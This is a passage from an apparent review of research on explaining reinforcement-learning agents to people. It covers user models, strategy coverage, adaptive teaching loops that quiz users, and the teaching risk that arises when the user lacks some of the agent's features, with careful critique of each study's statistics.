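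Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They showed people clips chosen by several criteria, including how often the agent visited a state and how certain it was of its action. People who saw only good or only bad moments formed wrong expectations of how well the agent would perform. A mixture of frequently and rarely visited states gave people a more accurate understanding of the agent.

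Some summaries leave users less to infer. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a method for summarising what teams of robots do when each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. The method turns each simulated mission into a diagram that shows every robot's full sequence of tasks and which tasks must come before others. In a study, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly after seeing the most frequent plans as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules. The same people answered 3.1 correctly with a separate graph for each robot, a significant and large difference (t(19) = 4.2, d = 0.96).

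The separate graphs were a fairly weak baseline, because Boggess and colleagues had adapted them from a method for single agents. They don't show cooperation, so participants had to work it out by comparing the graphs. Each robot's most likely sequence may also not be part of the team's most likely plan. Participants answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another, and they could mostly read the answers from the ordering rules without extrapolating. The study therefore shows that a good layout can help without a user model, but not how well people would predict situations that the summary leaves out.

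### A user who infers goals imprecisely

Where users do have to extrapolate, an explainer can keep a user model but assume that the user reasons less precisely. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) took this approach with a simulated self-driving car in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. They wanted passengers to be able to predict, for instance, whether the car would speed up and merge ahead of another car or slow down and merge behind it.

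As in the work of Brown and Niekum, the car's reward is a weighted sum of features, here including its closeness to the other car, its acceleration and how much it turns. The user starts with a probability for every possible set of weights w, then revises these probabilities after each example. If ξ₁ to ξₙ are the paths the car took in n situations, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

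where ∝ means "is proportional to". The explainer looks for the situations that make the user assign the highest probability to the car's true weights. The user models differ only in P(ξ | w), which is how likely the user thinks the observed path would be if the car had weights w.

A user who infers exactly keeps a set of weights only if no other path would have earned more under it:

P(ξ | w) = 1 if w · φ(ξ) ≥ w · φ(ξ′) for every possible path ξ′, and 0 otherwise

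Here φ(ξ) adds up the features along the path. This is the same test as the inequalities behind SCOT, and it makes sense for a program. A person, however, can't reliably tell the best path from one that is very slightly worse. Huang and colleagues therefore compared the observed path ξ with ξ_w, the path the car would have taken if its weights were w, and let d be the distance between them. They considered two rules for using this distance:

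- **Deterministic:** P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 if d > τ. The user rules out w only if the two paths differ by more than the tolerance τ.
- **Probabilistic:** P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λd). The user never rules out w completely, but finds it less likely the further apart the paths are. The setting λ controls how quickly the probability falls.

They combined each rule with three ways of measuring distance:

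- **Reward:** d = w · φ(ξ_w) − w · φ(ξ), the reward that a car with weights w would lose by taking the observed path.
- **Euclidean:** d = (1/T) × Σ ‖s_t(ξ_w) − s_t(ξ)‖, the average gap between the car's states on the two paths over T moments. This describes a user who confuses paths that look alike.
- **Strategy:** d = 0 if both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging in front, and infinity if they don't.

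Suppose the observed car merges in front of another car, and a car with weights w would also merge in front, but on a path that is 2 units away on average. The exact user rules out w if the observed path has even slightly less reward under w than that other path. With Euclidean distance and τ = 3, the deterministic user keeps w. With λ = 1, the probabilistic user multiplies the probability of w by e⁻², or about 0.14. The strategy user treats the two paths as the same.

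Exact inference is the deterministic rule with reward distance and τ = 0. The probabilistic rule with reward distance is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, which Lage and colleagues later used for their goal-inferring user. With strategy distance, both rules describe the same user, so there are five distinct approximate models instead of six.

Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ without measuring people's tolerance. They assumed that people would benefit from seeing several examples, so they picked the settings that produced the largest number of different examples, provided that the later ones raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. The approximate models therefore have some psychological motivation, but nobody had fitted them to people.

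### Which summaries tolerated the wrong model

Huang and colleagues created 21,216 traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other car. For each user model, a greedy search chose up to ten situations to show the car's behaviour. For the exact user, the search stopped after one situation because it ruled out all the wrong weights.

They then gave each summary and a random one to seven ideal users: the exact user and the six combinations of rule and distance, counting the strategy user twice. Each user assigned the highest probability to the true weights after seeing its own summary, though the exact user did equally well with all eight summaries, including the random one. The other users learned very little from random examples. The summaries built with Euclidean distance were the most robust and worked well for users with different models.

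This is partly because a tolerant user needs more decisive examples. If a path is different enough for a user with a large τ to rule out some weights, a user with a smaller τ and the same distance measure can rule them out too. A summary that works for the tolerant user will therefore also work for the stricter one, but the reverse need not hold. An explainer who is unsure how precisely someone reasons would do better to assume too little precision than too much.

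All seven users infer goals, so the simulations don't test whether Euclidean summaries would also work for a user who imitates.

### What happened with people

Next, Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who could correctly name the car's two possible goals afterwards. Each person saw the examples chosen for one user model, either exact inference or one of the five approximations. For each of six new situations, they then predicted which of four paths the car would take and rated their confidence in each path from 1 to 7. Their score was their confidence if they predicted correctly and minus their confidence if they didn't, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The score therefore differs from reconstruction accuracy.

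Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference, even though they produced more examples. The best was the deterministic rule with Euclidean distance, which gave significantly higher scores than exact inference (p = 0.025). Euclidean distance also did best on average and reward distance worst, but the difference between the distance measures was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The number of examples was almost unrelated to performance (r = 0.03), so the best model probably didn't score higher simply because it showed more of them.

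The comparison with exact inference is weaker than its p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best of five models and to test it. The top model will have ranked first partly because it happened to get a good group of participants. A simple correction for choosing among five models multiplies the p-value by five, to 0.125. Testing the chosen model on new participants would have been fairer.

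Even a user model that beats exact inference might do no better than choosing examples without a user model. To check this, the researchers recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, they generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one of median informativeness. People who had seen the best model's examples scored higher than this group, but not significantly so (p = 0.23). Examples chosen by assuming exact inference seemed to do worse than random ones, so a precise but wrong user model may be worse than none.

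### Showing both sides of a choice

When Huang and colleagues looked for the cause of people's mistakes, they found that it mattered which strategies people had seen. The situations that required the car to respond to another vehicle came in three types, each with two strategies:

| Situation | One strategy | The opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The car must merge into a lane with another car in it | speed up and merge in front | slow down and merge behind |
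| A car is ahead in the same lane | stay behind it | change lanes to pass |
| A car is close behind in the same lane | speed up | change lanes |

People did well on tests where the car used a strategy they had already seen. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had only seen the car merge in front of others tended to think it always would.

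The researchers summarised this pattern in a single number for each test situation. If people had seen x examples of the correct strategy, the number was x. If they had seen none of the correct strategy but y of its opposite, it was −y. For example, after three examples of merging in front and none of merging behind, the number would be 3 if merging in front was correct and −3 if merging behind was. This number correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83). The researchers devised it after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation would probably be lower in a new experiment. They also used group averages, which usually give a higher correlation than individual scores.

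Goal inference alone doesn't easily explain the mistake. Someone who had worked out how the car trades safety against speed could predict that it would merge in front when there was room and behind when there wasn't. The participants seem instead to have applied what they saw to every situation of the same type, much as the imitating user did in the corridor. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model based only on IRL is not enough. They suggest that people may learn the car's behaviour directly, use a richer set of features, or first guess the strategy and then the exact path. Their experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

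For an explainer, the remedy is the same under each of them, which is to show both strategies. Huang and colleagues added this requirement, which they call coverage, to their search:

maximise P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ × (number of different strategies shown)

Here w* is the car's true set of weights, and λ is a switch, unrelated to the λ in the earlier probabilistic rule. It stays at 0 while new examples noticeably raise the probability of w*. When they no longer do, λ changes to 1 and the search adds examples of strategies that are still missing. The user model still determines which example of each missing strategy to show.

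The researchers tested this version on new participants. For comparison, they showed another group one randomly chosen situation for each of eight strategies: the six in the table and two for when the other car didn't get in the way. They recruited 63 people for the two groups and kept 53. The table compares each method with the random examples from the earlier experiment.

| How the explainer chose the examples | p-value compared with random examples |
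|---|---|
| Best user model, no coverage requirement | 0.23 |
| Coverage, with random examples of each strategy | 0.159 |
| Coverage and the best user model | 0.049 |

Only the combination did significantly better than random examples, and it had the highest average score of the four groups. Coverage seems to have helped, and the user model seems to have added something by finding a more informative example of each strategy. This is weak evidence against dropping the user model entirely, because Huang and colleagues report no direct test between the two coverage groups. They could have performed equally well even though only one did significantly better than random examples.

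The p-value of 0.049 is also just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct it for multiple comparisons. Multiplying it by three, for the three comparisons in the table, gives about 0.15. They also report that coverage on its own had a nearly significant effect across the four groups (p = 0.07), but the test statistic they give, F(1, 107) = 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

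The main evidence for coverage is therefore the pattern in people's mistakes, and some of the other results fit that pattern. In the highway experiment by Amitai and Amir, people made mistakes after seeing an agent in only one lane. In some simulations by Lage and colleagues, many short runs worked better than a few long ones.

Coverage also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide what counts as a different kind of behaviour, and the user may divide it up differently. Huang and colleagues could list eight strategies because their road had only one other car. A treatment policy for HIV might involve many more, and a summary of 12 states can't show them all if there are more than 12. The explainer then has to choose which to leave out, and needs some idea of what the user will assume about them.

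Showing every kind of behaviour can also give a false impression of how common each one is. If a car merges behind others only once in a hundred times, a summary with one example of each merging strategy could lead a user to expect them equally often. Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely each situation is, so that they don't give single events too much or too little weight. Boggess and colleagues did something similar for their robot teams by showing how often each plan had occurred in 100 simulated missions.

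## The case for adjusting the explanation to each user's answers

An explainer who picks every example in advance has to guess what each one will teach. A user may misread an example, forget it, or already know what it shows. Users also change as they gain experience with a system. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided when to request a new machine translation, and their decisions improved gradually from question to question. An explainer who checks what the user has understood so far can choose the next example based on that.

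This makes the explanation a loop. The explainer starts with a probability for each thing the user might believe about the agent, then repeats four steps:

1. Show a demonstration, which is a short run of the agent's behaviour, chosen to correct the beliefs the user probably holds.
2. Ask the user to predict what the agent will do in a new situation.
3. Raise the probability of the beliefs that would explain the user's answer, and lower the others.
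4. Use the new probabilities to choose the next demonstration.

### Choosing the example the user would not expect

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) focuses on choosing demonstrations. One of its examples is a robot that delivers packages across a grid with patches of mud. The user knows that mud and the number of moves both affect the robot's reward, but not by how much. Mud lowers the reward by as much as three moves do.

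The robot first makes a two-move detour around some mud, which shows a user who infers its goals that crossing mud is at least as bad for the robot as making two moves. The user might still think mud is far worse than that and expect the robot to take a long detour next time. A good second demonstration would use a map where the detour takes four moves, because the robot walks through the mud there.

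SCOT compares the robot's path with alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then returns to its own policy, so it doesn't check for this kind of surprise. On the second map, one of these alternatives avoids the mud at first and then goes through it anyway, which makes no sense under any set of reward weights. Lee and colleagues argue that people instead compare the robot's path with the whole path they expected (the "human's counterfactual").

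The algorithm keeps a region of reward weights the user might have in mind. At the start, it assumes only that the user knows each move reduces the reward. It draws several sets of weights from the region and plans the path a user would expect under each set. For every possible demonstration, it uses the same kind of inequality as SCOT to work out which weights the user could rule out by comparing the expected path with the real one. It selects the demonstration that shrinks the region most, then repeats the process from the smaller region until no demonstration would shrink it further.

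This method adapts each example to what the user should believe by that point, but the program doesn't ask the user questions to check. It assumes that the user has learned everything each demonstration implies.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm online with 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. The study used three tasks: the delivery task, one with two kinds of tile that carried a penalty, and one where the robot could save effort by picking up a skateboard or following a path. The researchers disguised the objects as abstract shapes and told participants which features mattered. In each task, participants watched five or seven demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path on six new maps.

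Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen with expected paths, and the other half saw ones chosen with one-action alternatives. Within each half, some participants learned about the features gradually, for example about mud before any trade-off between mud and recharging. The table shows the share of paths that each group predicted correctly.

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually? | Easy maps | Hard maps | All maps |
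|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action | no | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| One-action | yes | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Expected path | no | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Expected path | yes | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Using expected paths made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.49). It lowered accuracy on easy maps from 90% to 83% and raised it on hard maps from 37% to 44%, and participants reported more mental effort. The loss on easy maps came entirely from the group that was shown all the features at once, which did significantly worse than each of the other three groups. Introducing the features gradually seems to have prevented the loss, although it had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.18).

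In theory, all four sets of demonstrations gave the same amount of information about the weights, and a user who inferred goals perfectly would have learned equally well from any of them. People's difficulty therefore probably came from the size of the steps. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first demonstrations were too surprising for some people, and suggest testing learners between demonstrations.

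The model of users' beliefs was more successful at predicting which maps people would find hard. It rated a map harder if fewer of the weights a user might have in mind would lead to the correct path. People predicted 86% of paths correctly on the maps it rated easy, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. An explainer can therefore track users' beliefs to predict where they are likely to go wrong, though this doesn't guarantee better teaching.

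### Testing and correcting as the user learns

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added the missing questions. Their program represents the user's belief with a particle filter, which is a collection of candidate reward weights, each with its own probability. A demonstration divides the candidates into those that fit it and those that don't. A wrong answer also divides them, because only some weights would make the user's answer better than the correct one. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by

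1 if the weights fit the evidence, and exp(−κd) if they don't

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This works like the probabilistic rule of Huang and colleagues, with κ in place of λ, except that d is how far the weights lie on the wrong side of the dividing line. No candidate drops to zero, so the program can cope with a user who gives an answer that an earlier demonstration should have ruled out. In the 2022 algorithm, weights that left the region never came back.

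The program teaches in short lessons, such as one on the penalty for mud. After the demonstrations, it gives a test that looks as different from them as possible. If the user gets it wrong, the program shows the correct path, a simpler demonstration of the point they missed, and another test. If they fail again, it keeps giving tests and corrections until they succeed, then starts the next lesson.

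Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online for the user study and excluded two, which left 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw a fixed series of demonstrations chosen by the 2022 method. The second group saw the same series, but also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they made a mistake. The third group went through the full loop. All three groups learned the delivery and skateboard tasks, then predicted the robot's path on six new maps for each task.

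The researchers measured regret, which is the reward someone would lose by following their predicted path instead of the best one. Average regret was 0.24 with the full loop and 0.42 with fixed demonstrations, a 43% reduction (p = 0.027). Most of the difference came from the harder skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the loop and 0.62 without it. For the delivery task, regret calculated from these averages was about 0.15 with the loop and 0.22 without it.

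People didn't notice the benefit. The loop had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood the robot (p = 0.41) or how much they felt each step had helped. In the skateboard task, people who got tests and corrections but no further demonstrations rated the teaching as less usable than people who got no tests did, and several of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

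It is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting to each person. The full loop also let people practice the task they would later face and corrected their mistakes. The group with only tests and corrections had an average regret of 0.29, closer to the full loop's 0.24 than to the third group's 0.42, although it did not differ significantly from either. A stricter comparison would give some participants the sequence of tests and demonstrations produced by another person's answers. They would get the same practice and corrections, but the sequence would not respond to their own mistakes.

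### Tracking which policy the user has in mind

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) made this comparison more cleanly in *PPS*. Their method, Personalized Policy Summarization, tracks the user's belief about the agent's whole policy, not its reward. It starts with a list of policies the user might expect. For a rescue robot with four jobs, the researchers listed 24 policies, one for each possible order of the jobs. For a robot that docks behind one of five doors, they listed 32, one for each combination of doors it might use.

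The program asks questions in short quizzes, choosing situations where the answers should best reveal which policy the user has in mind. After a quiz, it finds the policy on the list that best fits the answers. With the setting that Qian and colleagues used, the update simplifies to

new probability = ⅔ × old probability + ⅓ if this policy fits the quiz best, or + 0 if it doesn't

If all 24 rescue policies start equally likely and three quizzes in a row point to the same one, that policy's probability rises from 4% to 36%, then 57%, then 72%. A quiz moves the estimate by the same amount whether the answers fit one policy clearly better than another or only slightly better.

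The program also allows for demonstrations that the user fails to understand:

belief after a demonstration = p × (belief according to Bayes' rule) + (1 − p) × (belief before it)

The probability p that the user understands a demonstration starts at 0.5 and then equals the share of quiz questions the user has answered correctly. The program selects the demonstrations that should most increase the user's belief in the robot's true policy.

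In simulations, the program estimated users' beliefs well after about three quizzes of four questions each, but the simulated users answered in the way the program assumed. It was less accurate with people. The researchers told 33 people online what each robot was trying to do, then checked whether the program could identify the matching policy from three quizzes. It did so for 12 people in the rescue task and two in the door task. For another seven people in the rescue task and 12 in the door task, it picked a policy that agreed with the right one in about 96% of states. The program may not have caused all of the errors. People answered only about half of the door questions in line with what they had been told, so some of them may have had a different policy in mind.

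A second study, with 30 students, tested whether personalised demonstrations help. Everyone first learned a robot's old policy, then heard that a software update might have changed its behaviour. Both groups took quizzes without seeing the correct answers, but only one group's answers influenced which demonstrations it saw. When asked to rank the robot's objectives, that group scored 86% in the door task and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the other group.

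Qian and colleagues call these differences significant but give no test statistic, and each group had only 15 people. The personalised group also scored higher on questions about the robot's next action, which come closer to measuring reconstruction accuracy, but Qian and colleagues don't specifically call that difference significant.

An explainer who knows what users learned before an update may not need to quiz them after it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared four ways of showing an agent's old and new behaviour side by side. Demonstrations that emphasised the differences between the two helped people judge whether the agent had improved and predict its behaviour more generally. They also counteracted people's tendency to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

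A list of policies works only if it includes the agent's true policy, and a longer list takes more computation. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein try to avoid both problems in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers. Their method uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a probability distribution over all possible rewards, then draws samples from it to represent what the user might believe. It scores each action a in state s by

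P(a | s, true reward) ÷ average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards R

If the agent would take an action with probability 0.9 but the sampled rewards give that action an average probability of 0.3, the score is 3. If the user already expects the action with probability 0.9, the score is 1. The method plans whole demonstrations with high total scores, so it can lead the agent through unremarkable states to reach a revealing one.

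Choudhury and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a small grid with three goals of different value. They report that the simulated user's reward estimates improved and leave experiments with people and comparisons with machine teaching to future work. Like the 2022 algorithm, the method updates its estimate of the user's belief from the demonstrations alone, without asking the user any questions.

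### When the user does not infer goals

A loop can reveal that a user has misunderstood a demonstration, but it still needs a user model to interpret their answers, and that model can be wrong. In the nine-cell corridor, for example, suppose the program assumes that the user infers goals when they actually imitate. The program shows the agent staying in cell 6 and going right in cell 1, then asks what the agent will do in cell 5. The user copies the nearest example and answers "stay".

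An agent heading for a goal would stay in cell 5 only if cell 5 were the goal, so the program concludes that the user has the wrong goal. It corrects them by showing that the agent goes right from cell 5, then asks about cell 4. The user copies the new example and correctly answers "right". A goal-inferring user would know from these examples that the goal is cell 6, so the program has no reason to ask more. But the imitating user still expects the agent to stay in cells 7, 8 and 9.

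A program that tested more widely could have helped this user without detecting that they imitate. If it had also asked about cell 7 and shown that the agent goes left there, the user would have predicted all the remaining cells correctly. In their 2024 study, Lee and colleagues deliberately chose tests that look unlike the demonstrations, which should expose some imitating users in the same way. But their program would still attribute the mistakes to beliefs about rewards, and might choose the wrong demonstration to correct them.

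People's correct answers can be just as ambiguous. Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people to predict what various algorithms would do and compared their mental models with each algorithm's objective. People whose model matched completely were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their model matched poorly or not at all. A program that treated their correct answers as proof of understanding would stop teaching them too early.

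Tracking policies instead of rewards would help if the list included the policies that imitation produces. After seeing cells 1 and 6, the imitating user in the corridor believes the agent goes right in cells 1 to 3 and stays everywhere else. No single goal would lead to that policy, so a list with one policy per goal would leave it out. Qian and colleagues built their lists from combinations of doors and orders of jobs, so their lists have the same drawback.

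A better remedy would be to track the user's method along with their beliefs. *Not all users are the same* (2021) describes a similar approach, which infers during the interaction which of several known types a user belongs to. In the corridor, asking about cell 4 just after the first two examples would separate the two methods, because a goal-inferring user would answer "right" and an imitating user would answer "stay". Suppose both methods are equally likely at first, and users give their own method's answer 90% of the time and each of the other two answers 5%. An answer of "stay" raises the probability of imitation from 50% to about 95%. The program might have to ask again for every new agent, since Lage and colleagues found that people's methods vary with the context.

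### What the questions cost

Every question takes time that the explainer could have spent showing another example. In the corridor, showing cells 1, 5, 6 and 7 lets both kinds of user predict the other five cells perfectly, without any questions. Adjusting the explanation to each user's answers is therefore worthwhile only if it works better than a longer fixed summary that takes the user the same time.

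Lee and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2024. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in the skateboard task, so the typical person in the full loop did better without more steps. However, people who kept failing tests could go through many more, and one of the two people excluded from the study had needed an extreme number. The study also counted steps rather than minutes, and predicting a path may take longer than watching one.

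The questions were a bigger burden on participants in the study by Qian and colleagues. In each task, participants answered 18 questions, and the program used the answers to personalise only six demonstrations. The researchers withheld the correct answers to keep the comparison fair, so participants learned little directly from the questions. In practice, an explainer could reveal the correct answer after each question, so that the question also served as an example. Sixteen of the 30 participants, when asked how they would divide their time, chose three quarters for demonstrations and one quarter for questions.

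Users can also direct the explanation themselves, so the explainer doesn't have to work out what they misunderstand. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let people set up a situation and see what a robot would do in it. Each of 24 participants learned about three robots, seeing 25 examples (state-action pairs) for each. For one robot, the method of Huang and colleagues chose the examples. For another, participants requested the examples themselves, and for the third, they requested some and a program chose the rest.

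The way people learned had no significant effect on how well they predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or understood their objectives (p = 0.22). The largest difference that Qian and Unhelkar highlight was for a recycling robot, where people scored 90% with the mixture and 68% with the program's examples alone. But only eight people per method learned about that robot. People who requested all their own examples did about as well as those who had the mixture.

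This suggests that people can often tell what they don't yet understand, whether they infer goals or imitate. But they can't ask about behaviour that has never occurred to them. Someone who wrongly feels sure that a robot always takes the nearest door has no reason to ask for a counterexample.

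## The case for fixing the features before the inference method

Users may not describe each state by the features in a user model, although programs that build summaries or quizzes around the model normally assume that they do. Lage and colleagues showed people a summary of the gridworld agent or the HIV agent, asked them to predict its actions in other states, and then asked how they had decided. The gridworld participants were told that the agent navigates only by tile colour and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they started, but one still concluded that the agent was "trying to get to the center of the screen".

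This person was inferring a goal, so a summary built for goal inference would have matched their method. But SCOT chooses examples that rule out wrong weights for the colours, and a preference for the centre isn't a weight for any colour. The examples could have contradicted that preference only by luck.

Position also mattered to some of the people who imitated. The paper's appendix classifies 14 descriptions of the gridworld task as imitation, although the main text counts 11. Seven of the 14 people used colour, for example by copying what the agent did on other tiles of the same colour. Four copied the arrows on surrounding tiles, and three followed the general direction of the arrows. The simulation of the imitating user included the colours of neighbouring tiles but not a tile's position on the grid.

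In the HIV task, each patient appeared as a bar chart of six biomarkers. Most people who described imitating said only that they looked for a similar chart. Ten compared the bars with one another, and some of them looked at the chart's overall shape. Another participant looked for an "inverse parabola". The shape depends on the order of the bars, which has nothing to do with the agent. If the researchers had drawn the bars in a different order, the simulated user would have made the same predictions, but some of these people might not have.

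Lage and colleagues suggest that such differences may partly explain why people predicted less accurately than the simulated users. If so, an explainer who correctly guesses whether someone infers goals or imitates will gain little until they both describe the states the same way.

### What a missing feature can cost

Researchers can sometimes calculate how much harm a difference in features can do. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a teacher who demonstrates a task to a program that lacks some of the teacher's features. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learns from a human driver. The driver may respond to high-level features of the traffic, but the car has only distance sensors and cameras.

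As in the earlier work on IRL, the reward for being in state s is w* · φ(s), with the true weights w* scaled here to have length 1. The learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest.

The learner looks for a policy that meets each feature it can see as often as the teacher's policy does. The two policies may still differ in features that the learner can't see, and this matters only if those features affect the reward. The teaching risk measures how much they do:

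ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that the learner can't detect. The teaching risk is the largest difference in reward that an undetectable change of length 1 can make. It equals the length of the projection of w* onto the space of undetectable changes. It ranges from 0, when the reward depends only on what the learner can detect, to 1, when it depends only on what the learner can't.

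Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell is its own feature, so w* is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) divided by its length, √2.5. They consider a learner that recognises only cell 3. The other rows in this table apply the same definition to learners that recognise more cells.

| Cells the learner recognises | Values of the hidden cells | Teaching risk |
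|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | √(2.5/2.5) = 1 |
| 3 and 5 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 | √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | −0.5, 0.5 | √(0.5/2.5) ≈ 0.45 |

Cell 3 is worth nothing, so a learner that recognises only this cell sees none of the reward. Learning to recognise cell 5 next lowers the risk to 0.77, while learning to recognise cell 4 instead would lower it only to 0.95.

The paper's Theorem 1 turns the teaching risk into a limit on how much worse the learner can do than the teacher. Let μ(π) be the discounted total of each feature that policy π can expect to meet, and let π_T and π_L be the policies of the teacher and the learner. If ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε, meaning that the two policies look nearly the same to the learner, then

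|w* · μ(π_T) − w* · μ(π_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × D

The left side is the difference in true reward between the two policies. D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A) measures how faithfully A preserves the differences it doesn't hide. It is the smallest length that A gives to any change of length 1 that is perpendicular to every undetectable change.

The proof divides the gap between the two policies' feature totals into a part the learner can see and a part it can't. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w* has length 1, it changes the reward by less than that. The hidden part has length at most D, and each unit of length changes the reward by at most ρ(A; w*), so it changes the reward by at most D·ρ(A; w*). Copying the teacher more closely lowers ε and so shrinks the first bound, but the second stays the same however good the demonstrations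 are.

### Why the best demonstrations can teach worse

In the row of five cells, the best policy is to go to cell 5 and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. If the teacher demonstrates this policy to the learner that recognises only cell 3, the learner can tell how often the agent passes through cell 3, but not which side it ends up on. A policy that goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2 passes through cell 3 equally often, so the learner may adopt that one and earn a long-run average of −0.75 per step instead of 0.75.

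The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4. The learner may again adopt the mirror image and alternate between cells 2 and 3, but then it loses only 0.25 per step. Its worst case is therefore better after suboptimal demonstrations than after optimal ones. The advantage applies only to the worst case, because if the learner were equally likely to adopt either version, its average reward would be zero after both kinds of demonstration.

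An explainer can't demonstrate a worse policy in this way, because a summary has to show what the agent really does. If the agent follows the best policy, a user who adopts the mirror image will be wrong about the agent's direction in cells 2, 3 and 4, the only cells where it has a choice. Choosing true examples carefully doesn't help a user who can't tell the two sides apart.

A missing feature can also make the agent look irrational. Haug and colleagues show, under a technical assumption about the possible feature totals, that when the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy isn't optimal for any reward the learner can express. To a user who infers goals, the agent would then seem to make mistakes whatever goal they consider. If the risk is small, however, the agent looks nearly optimal for at least one goal.

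### Choosing which features to teach

Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher add features as well as give demonstrations. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, starts with a fixed list of teachable features. In each round, it teaches the one that lowers the teaching risk most, and the learner then retrains on the teacher's demonstrations. The list must be limited, because otherwise the teacher could teach w* itself as a single feature, which would amount to telling the learner the reward.

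In simulated grids of 20 by 20 cells, TRGREEDY consistently did better than teaching features at random. It did almost as well as a method that simulated the learner's training with each remaining feature and then taught the one that helped most. Unlike that method, TRGREEDY doesn't require knowing how the learner learns, only what the learner can't see. This is the paper's best argument for dealing with features first, because it suggests that an explainer might be able to correct a user's view of the agent before finding out how the user makes inferences.

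The argument has limits even for programs. Theorem 1 covers any learner that matches the teacher's visible feature totals, but a user who copies the nearest example may not match them. The bound is also conservative. Learners in the simulations often did well despite a fairly high teaching risk, especially when later rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones, because they could then succeed by finding one good cell, even a distant one, without recognising the others.

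Haug and colleagues didn't test whether the result applies to people's predictions. They measured reward, which can be nearly right even when many predicted actions are wrong, as in one of the HIV simulations. Their teacher also knows A, whereas an explainer would have to find out which features a person uses. People watching an agent can usually see which way it moves, even if they don't know what distinguishes one cell from another.

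The theory also leaves out the mistake of adding a feature that doesn't matter. The learner's features are always combinations of the true ones, so the learner can only overlook something that matters. The participants who read the gridworld by position had added position, which the agent ignored. Their teaching risk could be zero, because they could see every colour, and they would still predict the agent wrongly.

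### When the teacher groups things differently

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied differences in representation with human participants in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. A student sees a grid of items whose classes are hidden. The teacher, a program, reveals the label of one item from each class, and the student labels the rest. The program is designed for a student who gives each item the label of the nearest example, so it uses the centre of each class to choose the examples.

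The researchers shuffled the items on the teacher's grid to make the teacher's representation differ from the student's. An item in the middle of its class for the teacher might then be at the edge for the student, who would copy its label to the wrong neighbours. Like a badly matched summary, the label would still be true.

The researchers recruited 480 people and divided them equally among 24 conditions. Some people saw a six-by-six grid of blank cells, where an item's position was its only feature. Others saw a seven-by-seven grid of stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by features such as body and neck length. The classes were either the four quadrants of the grid or its columns. The teacher's grid had one of six levels of similarity to the student's.

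People generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher's grid was more like their own. Sucholutsky and colleagues report that shared representation could make up for a teacher's mistakes. People were about as accurate with an error-free teacher that had an alignment of 0.3 as with one that got 40% of labels wrong but had an alignment of 0.8.

No participant learned from the second teacher, though, because every teacher in the experiment with people was error-free. To estimate the effect of errors, the researchers changed some of the true labels afterwards and rescored the same answers. This shows how many answers would still have counted as correct, but not how people would have responded to a teacher's false labels. The trade-off also appeared in the purely simulated version, where the teacher's errors did affect what the students saw, but those students always copied the nearest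 example.

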